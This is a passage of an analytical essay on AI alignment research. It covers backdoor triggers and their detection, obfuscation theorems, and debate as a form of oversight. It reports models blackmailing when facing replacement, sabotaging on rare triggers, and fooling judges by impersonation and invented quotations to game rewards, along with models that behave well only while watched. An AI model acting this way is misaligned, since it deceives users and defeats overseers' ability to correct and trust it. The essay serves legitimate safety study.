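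This is a fair defence of the questions, but it doesn't show that the answers will apply to networks. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein could say that explaining why a practical system solves the problem had to wait until such systems existed, but capable systems now exist and the explanation is still missing. Natural latents may be the most promising route to one, since both conditions refer to quantities that researchers could try to estimate in a trained model. Whether to start from ideal agents or from networks is a separate dispute, to which theorems about the world models of capable agents are also relevant.

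### MIRI's change of course

MIRI itself no longer focuses on this research. In 2017 it started new projects, most of them private. At the end of 2020 it announced that they had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main focus. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that the best hope was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The agent foundations team left MIRI later that year.

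MIRI, which had argued longest for doing theory first, made this decision mainly because it thought the theory would probably come too late. It did not announce that the questions in its 2014 agenda were misconceived, and it helped fund Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper.

The work continues on a small scale elsewhere. Kosoy's research group, CORAL, has funding until about the end of 2027, according to *ALTER Israel 2026 mid year update* (2026). The money comes from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, AISI and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

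## Whether good behaviour in training can be predicted to continue

Suppose a company trains an assistant that behaves well unless its input contains a trigger, perhaps an unusual phrase, that makes it sabotage the user's work. The trigger occurs in one of every billion inputs, and nobody at the company knows about it. If people send the assistant a billion requests a day, it will sabotage about one a day, and many more if a news story makes the phrase popular. The five approaches would treat this model very differently, and at present none of them would reliably find the fault.

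A million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of including the trigger, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 billion tests.

### Sampling that looks for rare events

Researchers can do better than random testing if they know which output worries them. ARC's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested ways to estimate how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token is one particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) continued this work, using transformers with one to four layers and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

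One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects its estimate for the bias the search introduces. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero. ARC's alternative records the network's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into a part that bears on the token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so about 32,000 inputs yield about a billion combinations. This method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and in practice it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

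Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the rare event's probability in stages. They keep the activations that come closest to producing the token, generate variations on them, and repeat. If a tenth of the activations pass each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method beat ARC's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. An auditor who worries more about missing a failure than about raising a false alarm might still prefer the method that overestimates.

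Both activation methods assume that rare activations follow a pattern that researchers can learn from common ones. This assumption could fail if a trigger activates parts of the model that ordinary inputs leave idle. Sabotage is also much harder to specify than a single token.

### How each line would treat the trigger

ARC would try to calculate the probability of sabotage from the weights. It would need advice that describes the trigger's mechanism, a description of the inputs people send, and a program that recognises sabotage. The estimator would also have to be much more accurate than the matching sampling principle requires, since with enough compute for a million samples, the principle permits a typical error of about 30 times the true rate. If the advice left out the trigger, the estimate could be close to zero, as it would be with random testing.

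Singular learning theory is better suited to the question of whether training was likely to produce such a model at all. Suppose there are a billion training examples, so the trigger appears about once, and the faulty model's loss on that example is 10 higher than a sound model's. In the free energy formula, this worse fit adds 10 to the faulty model's total, and each unit of λ adds ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7. The faulty model is therefore still preferred if its λ is lower by more than about 0.48. A single ordinary direction in weight space contributes 0.5, so the data provide almost no protection, and the outcome depends on which model is simpler, as measured by λ. With a trillion examples, the trigger would appear about 1,000 times, and the faulty model's λ would have to be lower by about 360.

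This is fairly reassuring about arbitrary triggers, because adding an exception usually makes a model more complex. It is less reassuring about training-gaming, which might be simpler than the intended policy and differ from it only on rare inputs. The calculation also assumes that gradient descent favours the same models as the Bayesian learner. Measuring the finished network's LLC would hardly help, since the trigger adds only about 10⁻⁸ to the average loss.

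Debate has no step that searches for triggers. It could help the company recognise sabotage that occurs during training, and after deployment an opposing debater might point out sabotage to the judge. But if the opponent is a copy of the same model, it will see the same trigger, which could affect it too. A guarantee that allows errors in one case per thousand also allows sabotage set off by a rare trigger. AISI asks whether developers could oversee candidate actions before the model carries any out, which would let a judge block a rare error instead of only penalising it afterwards.

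Simplex would look for the model's belief about which source its input comes from. Suppose the trigger tends to appear in text from one rare source, to which the model initially gives a probability of one in a billion. Each token that is twice as likely under that source as under the alternatives doubles the source's odds, so 30 such tokens make the odds about even. A researcher could watch this belief rise before the sabotage began, but only if training had made the source worth tracking and the researcher could find where the model represents it. A probe fitted to ordinary inputs would probably have had no examples in which the belief was far from zero. Even a perfect probe would not reveal that the model responds to this belief with sabotage.

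Agent foundations would contribute a different kind of agent, rather than a way to measure a network like this. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by its worst case over a set of possibilities, so its guarantee does not depend on how rare the trigger is, as long as the set includes worlds with the trigger. Nobody knows how to train a large network to be such an agent. One open problem AISI lists is to find a class of hypotheses that would let an ideal learner plan in polynomial time, so that proofs could apply to systems that run on real hardware.

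### What carries a result beyond the training data

The theorems of singular learning theory use "generalisation" in a different sense from the one that matters to the company. The λ/n formula for a Bayesian learner's excess loss, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) also presents, covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data. With λ = 1,000 and a billion examples, the formula gives an excess loss of 10⁻⁶, a hundred times what the trigger contributes. A model can therefore perform excellently on average and still fail every time the trigger appears. If the trigger then becomes common, the formula no longer applies.

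Even on the original distribution, the theory is less complete for the LLC than for λ. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that researchers had established the LLC's relationship with generalisation only by experiment.

In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet did influence behaviour on strings that the training data left out. They knew the two rules a network might learn and what each would do with the missing strings, so they could use the theory to predict which rule a change in the data should favour. Nobody has a comparable list of the policies that a large language model might have learned, so researchers could use the theory to correctly identify the simplest solution and still not know how it behaves on the trigger. AISI's agenda still treats it as an open question whether LLCs measured during training can predict when a model's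 honesty will change.

An ARC-style estimator would handle a change of inputs more directly. The model's weights stay the same, so researchers would enter a description of the new input distribution and recalculate the probability of sabotage. But they would have to anticipate the change or search over possible changes.

### Whether samples can be trusted

Much of the evidence from singular learning theory and Simplex is unsafe to rely on under ARC's rule against extrapolating from samples. Singular learning theory's estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) average the loss over sampled weights and sampled data. Simplex fits a belief-state probe to some inputs and hopes it will work on others.

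The objection is strongest when training has shaped a model to look good on exactly what researchers measure. Developers normally train on a model's outputs and not on its LLC, so training has applied little direct pressure that would make the LLC misleading. That protection weakens if developers repeatedly use LLC measurements to choose the next round of training. It also doesn't help when the sample leaves out relevant inputs, such as those containing the trigger.

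Because of its strict rule, ARC still cannot match sampling on a trained network with 432 weights, while researchers in singular learning theory have used sampled quantities to choose training data for a model with 9 billion. For a fault that shows up in one input out of a hundred, sampled evidence is available now and often good enough. The case for ARC's rule depends on faults that are very rare or that a model conceals.

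### What finished weights can hide

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the trigger problem into a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. An attacker picks a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a function f* that gives the opposite answer to f on the trigger and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
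4. A defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the whole function and also gets one input, as a monitor would while a model is in use. The input matters because earlier cryptographic work showed that some backdoors cannot be detected from the model alone. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could put an oddity into f and remove it to make f*. The defender could not then tell which function was the altered one.

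With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of this kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. One strategy is to draw another function h at random, with probability proportional to

P(h) · e^(−m|h − f′|),

where f′ is the function the defender received, |h − f′| is the fraction of inputs on which the two differ, P is a prior, and m controls how close h stays to f′. The defender raises the alarm if h and f′ disagree on the given input.

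This works because changing f on a billionth of its inputs hardly affects which functions the defender draws. If m is 100 million, functions drawn around f* disagree with f on the trigger at most e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as often as functions drawn around f disagree with it on ordinary inputs. If the rate on ordinary inputs is 0.1%, the defender catches the backdoor more than 99.8% of the time.

The procedure closely resembles how researchers in singular learning theory sample weights around a trained network, so ARC's theorem gives some support to that kind of sampling. This support does not extend to large language models, because a neural network's VC dimension, d, generally grows at least in proportion to its number of weights. With d above a billion, the theorem guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-billion trigger. Christiano and colleagues also worry that if training tends to produce deceptive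 models, a defence that relies on a similar learning process may reproduce the deception. They think drawing nearby functions is more promising in this respect than training a replacement from the model's outputs.

Limits on computing power make the defender's position much worse. Cryptographers have shown, under well-studied assumptions, how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator. This is an efficient program that rewrites other programs without changing what they do, so that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from. The attacker can use it as follows:

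1. For f, take a function whose answers depend on a secret key and look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, and obfuscate it.
2. For f*, replace the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the same answers everywhere except on the trigger, where it reveals nothing about the right answer. Write in the wrong answer for the trigger by hand, and obfuscate the result.

An intermediate version, with the punctured key and the right answer on the trigger written in, shows why the defender loses. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in its answer on the trigger, and nobody can efficiently tell which answer is right without the original key. A defender with realistic computing power therefore does at most negligibly better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

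A defender has more information to use when the function is of a simpler kind. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer, and a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs. If two trees disagree about an input, they disagree about every input that reaches the same pair of leaves. If they disagree on only one in a billion inputs, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 30, so at least one leaf has a depth of 15 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 3% of random inputs reach leaves that deep. A defender who flags every input that does so will therefore rarely be wrong, and doesn't need to run the tree on any other input.

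Checking a function's parts one at a time can still fail, as Thomas Read showed with an example that Christiano and colleagues include. With 30 input bits, let f answer yes when the last two are both 1, and let f* also answer yes when the first 29 are all 1. The functions differ on exactly one input out of about 1.07 billion. Read wrote f* as a circuit in which every logic gate receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, so checking each gate for unusual activity will not detect that input. ARC's Winer similarly argues that a single neuron cannot be deceptively aligned, but that deception could lie in how neurons interact. He therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are simple and cannot combine to produce deception.

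### Watching the network form

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to obfuscate a network cryptographically, but much more likely to obfuscate it in a looser sense. They note that the attack fails if the defender has the original key. The key is part of how the attacker made f*, and developers similarly have the full history of their own models, including the training data. This is why ARC wants to record structure while training creates it. Winer believes that monitoring training is necessary for probes to work against an adversarial model.

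Winer illustrates the value of that history with AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without human examples. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed can reproduce every weight, but it takes a great deal of computation to run. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs that reproduce the network, each longer and faster than the one before. He admits that many of ARC's ideas here are half-baked.

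Singular learning theory also studies training as it happens, so it complements ARC's work here. ARC could look for new structure when the local learning coefficient (LLC) jumps, and use susceptibilities to help identify which data produced it. ARC could then use its estimator to predict what that structure does on inputs absent from the training data. Nobody has yet combined the methods this way. A circuit that matters for one input in a billion might form without a visible jump in the LLC. A mechanism for telling training from deployment might be easier to detect, because it would have to run on ordinary inputs too.

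### Whether attempts to shape training would fail together

Christiano objects more broadly to relying on a better understanding of training. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Many of these methods try to adjust training so that models generalise well. He thinks the success of these attempts is highly correlated, because very capable models may converge on training-gaming however developers set up the details of training.

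Using several methods provides much less safety if their failures are correlated. If five methods each have a 25% chance of failing, all five fail about 0.1% of the time when their failures are independent, but 25% of the time when they fail for the same reason.

Christiano thinks the shared cause would be that all these methods depend on behaviour developers can check, and in that behaviour a model that games its training looks the same as an aligned one. Penalties for cheating may only teach the model to avoid getting caught. He thinks ARC's plan would still work despite this problem because it predicts what a model will do from its mechanism, whatever training has produced. However, Christiano runs ARC, and its plan depends on explanations it has so far found only for tiny trained networks.

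Resolution's founders, several of whom came from Timaeus, also doubt that the AI companies' current methods will keep working. They call these methods reactive, meaning that they may work but give little insight into whether or when they will fail, so the founders are studying training more deeply. They argue that with a complete theory of deep learning, developers could rule out some kinds of misalignment by examining only the training data and the optimiser. They do not expect a complete theory, but think a partial one could improve the later stages of training fairly soon. AISI adds that forecasting when a model will start to scheme would let developers intervene before spending money on the full training run.

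This is a good reply as long as training-gaming depends on something developers can change. If it appears under every feasible training process, a theory that explained why would not prevent it, although developers could use the theory to recognise the danger in time to stop. Resolution partly hedges against this possibility by also supporting work on oversight and heuristic arguments. Neither side has settled the empirical question of whether capable models converge on training-gaming.

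### How alignment training generalises today

Developers share the theorists' concern. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in Reece's *Alignment and distrust* (2026), called generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced replacement. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers concluded that it had not carried over to situations where the models acted as agents.

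They tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals to misbehave in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the model's ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
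| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. It still matched the largest set of test-like examples with 1/28 of the text, and it did best on a separate automated audit for misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios raised test scores without reducing misbehaviour on held-out audits, so it made the test less informative. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model.

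Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model from the broader misalignment that can follow when it learns to exploit them.

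Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over to distant situations and some brought little improvement beyond the test it resembled. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. ARC's approach relies on the kind of full explanation to which this team now gives lower priority.

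*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes training fixes that AI agents developed for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, and an unknown trigger has none.

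*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a less welcome side effect. Researchers trained an open model with 20 billion parameters to have a particular character, using three versions of the rules. The share of harmful requests disguised as maths problems that it answered fell from 8.1% to at most 1.4%. On a different test, however, subtly misaligned answers rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%. The version that grounded its rules in values had the highest rate, so teaching a model the reasons for its rules does not always make it safer. The researchers found no severe misalignment on that test, and the judge had tagged some of the subtly misaligned answers as politically sensitive.

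None of the five theories predicted these results. The researchers found what worked by trying many datasets, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. The results show that the content of training data can change behaviour in situations very different from those it describes, which is a reason to study training. But they concern failures that occur often enough to measure. An evaluation of a few thousand scenarios can show a failure rate dropping from 22% to 1%, but it provides almost no evidence about a trigger that occurs once in a billion inputs.

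### Experiments that would favour one view

Researchers could test ARC's approach with planted triggers. They would train networks to misbehave only when the input contains one 30-bit pattern, which would occur in about one in a billion random inputs, and give the networks to teams that did not know the pattern. If a team could use the weights to estimate the rate of misbehaviour to within a factor of ten, with far less computation than a billion runs, ARC's central bet would look much stronger. Giving a second team the full training record as well would show how much that record improves the estimate. A planted trigger may be easier to find than one that arises naturally, so failure would be more informative than success.

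A test of singular learning theory should use behaviour for which nobody has listed the possible rules in advance. The data from *Teaching Claude Why* would suit this well. Before any retraining, researchers would use susceptibilities to rank its datasets by how much each should reduce misbehaviour on a held-out audit. If they correctly ranked the 3 million tokens of advice above the much larger sets of test-like examples, the theory would have predicted something about behaviour in new situations, which its theorems do not cover.

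A similar experiment could test Simplex's belief geometry. Researchers would train a network on artificial data with one very rare hidden state, fit a probe without any examples of that state, and predict where the network's activations for it should appear. If the actual activations matched the prediction, that would show that the geometry extends beyond the sample, which ARC doubts.

Researchers could test Christiano's claim about correlated failure on a series of increasingly capable models. They would train each model with several methods for shaping generalisation, on tasks with loopholes that the model has reason to think nobody monitors. If the methods began to fail at about the same level of capability, that would strongly support his argument. If some methods kept working, and researchers had used a theory of training to predict which ones, Resolution's approach would seem the more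 promising option.

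## Whether oversight by debate works in trained models

The theorems about debate describe what happens when both debaters play well enough. They don't establish whether training produces such debaters, or whether a weak judge then reaches better verdicts. The evidence up to late 2026 is partly encouraging. Debate has helped human judges and some AI judges, and in one large training experiment it largely kept a model from learning to fool a weaker judge. But these debates were short exchanges about a single answer. The first attempt to train models on a protocol designed to resist obfuscated arguments produced almost no learning.

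### Whether people judge better after a debate

Early experiments hid the evidence from the judge. Julian Michael, who worked on several of them, described the design in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Debaters who had read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argued over a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story had to answer using only their arguments and verified quotations. The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael's group hired members of New York University's debate team and found that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result with AI debaters, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning.

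A debater who can quote a hidden text supplies missing facts as well as arguments, so these results may not apply to a judge who has the evidence but can't evaluate it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used no hidden text. In that study, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

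This probably overstates debate's advantage. The debate group, with about 90 people, started ten points below the consultancy group, with about 80, and finished only nine points above it. With groups this small, a nine-point gap could easily be chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Judges were right 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident, but they were that confident in only 28% of verdicts. They also had a harder task than the judges in the theorems, because they had to decide the whole question rather than one small claim at the end of a long argument.

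Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style sways a judge. Each of 369 people read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so the shift shows the effect of manipulation selected to work. Training would select in much the same way, because it reinforces whatever wins. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel, but this experiment manipulated only one side at a time.

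### When the judge is a weaker model

Reinforcement learning needs far more verdicts than people can provide, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of the training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Results on other tasks were mixed.

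Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps. One model proposes a solution to a problem, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge, who can see the whole problem, decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer argues for its own solution. Their June paper, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics to the original code and logic tasks. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

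| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
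| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The paper reports that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases, and concludes that debate helps once the judge passes a capability threshold, which varies by subject. The result looks a little weaker when debate is compared with showing the judge the solution alone (last column), since debate then clearly helped in four cases. In maths, gpt-oss-20B did just as well with the solution alone, so debate merely avoided the harm that consultancy did.

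Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the code task, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16–31% once a critic had spoken. The rest of the time it mostly summarised the arguments.

Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, because the questions a critic gets wrong tend to be harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the judge simply accepting the answers of a critic that classifies better than it does.

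In a comment on the post, Michael objected that the experiment was more like a grader with extra scaffolding than an adversarial debate. The authors agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of game. The objection matters because the theorems are about debaters that try to mislead the judge, and no model in this experiment had been trained to do that. Rebuttals also made no measurable difference to the successful judges, although in theory debate's power comes from following a disagreement down through many steps.

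When Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A capability threshold would explain these two results, but not that of Claude Sonnet 4, which started out about as accurate as GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be chance.

### Training models to win

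In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate about stories the judge hadn't read, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. This was an improvement in the judge's answers, but developers ultimately want the trained model's own answers to improve.

The best evidence that oversight by debate can work in trained models comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. Its only reward for correctness came from a judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. In the baseline, the model plays Alice, who submits a solution for the judge to rule on. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who argues that the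 solution is wrong. The judge votes eight times, and each player's reward is the fraction of votes they receive. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

In the baseline, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.75%, against 72.63% for the baseline and 77.31% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed

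(74.75 − 72.63)/(77.31 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The stability is more useful than the extra two points. A developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

The researchers instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him for getting them rejected. He did not become honest, and by late in training he rarely conceded. In early runs with no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Penalising critiques over a limit of 50 to 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made this judge more reliable, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

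The theorems show that when Alice is right, she can win even if Bob is dishonest, provided that the judge decides the final claim correctly. The weakened judge often got that claim wrong. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to attack them with spurious objections. Sometimes the critic agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the proposer still did best by giving a good one. Debate can therefore improve a model's answers even while the debates get worse, but it is unclear how long this can last.

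Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many attempts and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each of 28 questions, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. On programming tasks, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. If that also held in training, developers could use a fixed critic instead of training two models against each other.

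Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where fixed critics did no better than the baseline. Selecting from 50 attempts cannot find a trick that emerges only after thousands of updates, so I expect Arcadia's method to understate what a trained critic adds. Arcadia considers the question open, partly because its measurements were too noisy to detect a small benefit.

### A first test of prover-estimator debate

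In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The claims were about answers to questions on long passages, and larger models checked the last subclaim. Guan and Hou updated Bob five times as often as Alice, in line with the theorists' advice to train him more.

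Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was negative or close to zero, and her behaviour barely changed. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Most of the work used models with 1 billion parameters, but models with 3 and 8 billion did no better.

Guan and Hou say that the agents converged to degenerate strategies, and they attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the prover failed to learn a strategy, since it hardly changed during training. The theorem also assumes that Alice can produce a stable argument and answer her own subclaims, which these models plainly could not do. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, that their debates were shallow, and that they did not test obfuscated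 arguments. They also trained Bob on the correct label for each subclaim, which developers would not have for the questions that matter most.

The weak reward signal could still be a problem for larger models. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, developers could tell whether training had succeeded from Alice's average payoff. If the stability parameter ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/4⁴, or about 0.0039 per debate. If she answers 10% of questions wrongly, a good Bob can limit her average to about 0.0035. If payoffs typically vary by 0.5 from one debate to the next, it takes more than a million debates to reduce the random error in the average to the difference between these two figures. The test also requires a well-trained Bob, since Alice could earn a high payoff by lying to a poor one.

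### Which equilibria training can reach

Gradient descent can miss an equilibrium even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses a number x, the other chooses y, and the first wins xy from the second. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing only their own number. But if both follow their gradients at the same time with step size η, the new values are

x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y − ηx,

so x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step takes them further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 139 steps.

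Kenton and colleagues checked for similar trouble by pitting versions of Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob. They saw no clear cycles, and both players seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training. But players can stop improving before they find their best strategies. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. He could recognise errors, but the judge's stubbornness or noisy verdicts may have made it hard for him to learn how to use that ability.

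Resolution's founders say that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. They hope that learning theory and game theory will show which equilibria training can reach. Singular learning theory suggests one way they could do this. Suppose that bluffing earns a debater 0.01 less reward per debate than careful checking, but is simpler, with a learning coefficient λ that is lower by 100. By the free energy formula for reinforcement learning, a Bayesian learner prefers bluffing until n/log n exceeds 10,000, where n is the number of debates. This happens at about 117,000 debates. A developer who could measure these quantities might know whether to keep training or change the debate's rules.

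However, the formula covers one agent in a fixed environment. In a debate, the opponent is part of the environment and keeps learning, so how much a debater loses by bluffing changes during training. Researchers would have to extend the theory to two learners before relying on such a forecast. The October 2026 protocol might make this easier, because honesty is the best choice there whatever the opponent does, but none of the experiments described here used it.

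Debate could help singular learning theory in return. Patterning, which uses the theory to choose training data, needs someone to specify the target behaviour. In the experiments so far, researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted. On questions nobody can check directly, debate verdicts could supply the target. If the judge has a consistent bias, though, patterning would teach the model that bias more efficiently.

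Michael doubts that even reliable verdicts would be enough for alignment. A judge can check whether an answer is true, or whether a model followed its instructions, without knowing what the user wanted. Users may also be wrong about what they want, or a model may have manipulated them into wanting it. He sees no way at present to get the feedback users would give after careful reflection. Debate might therefore provide a good target for honesty but not for everything people mean by alignment.

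### What a model knows but cannot argue for

Suppose a model has learned to predict from thousands of faint cues whether a chemical is toxic. Its prediction may be right even if the model can't break it into claims a person could judge. If every available argument for the prediction is unstable, prover-estimator debate rejects it even when it is true. The model could instead give the stable argument that it was right in 950 of the last 1,000 cases. But this works only where people eventually learn the answers, and a good record on those cases does not show that the model is honest about the others.

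ARC's original aim of eliciting latent knowledge is more ambitious than debate. ARC wants to learn what a model predicts from the mechanism that produces the prediction, so the model would not have to argue for it. ARC currently has no working method for doing this.

ARC also needs a good judge, because its plan for training against rare catastrophes depends on a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs. Suppose the true risk is one in a million and the detector misses 30% of catastrophes. A perfect estimate of how often the detector fires would be 7 in 10 million. Training could then reduce that estimate almost to zero while leaving the 3 in 10 million that the detector misses unchanged, or even making them more common. Alice failed the same way in the DeepMind baseline, where optimising against a fixed judge favoured whatever the judge got wrong.

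A debate might make a better detector than a single model. But ARC would then have to estimate the outcome of a debate between large networks, across all the inputs the model might receive. That is much harder than analysing one classifier, and ARC still struggles to analyse even tiny trained networks.

### Models that behave well only while someone is judging

Debate rewards a model only for its outputs, so even a perfectly accurate judge cannot distinguish an honest model from one that gives the same answers but would sabotage its work as soon as the judging stopped.

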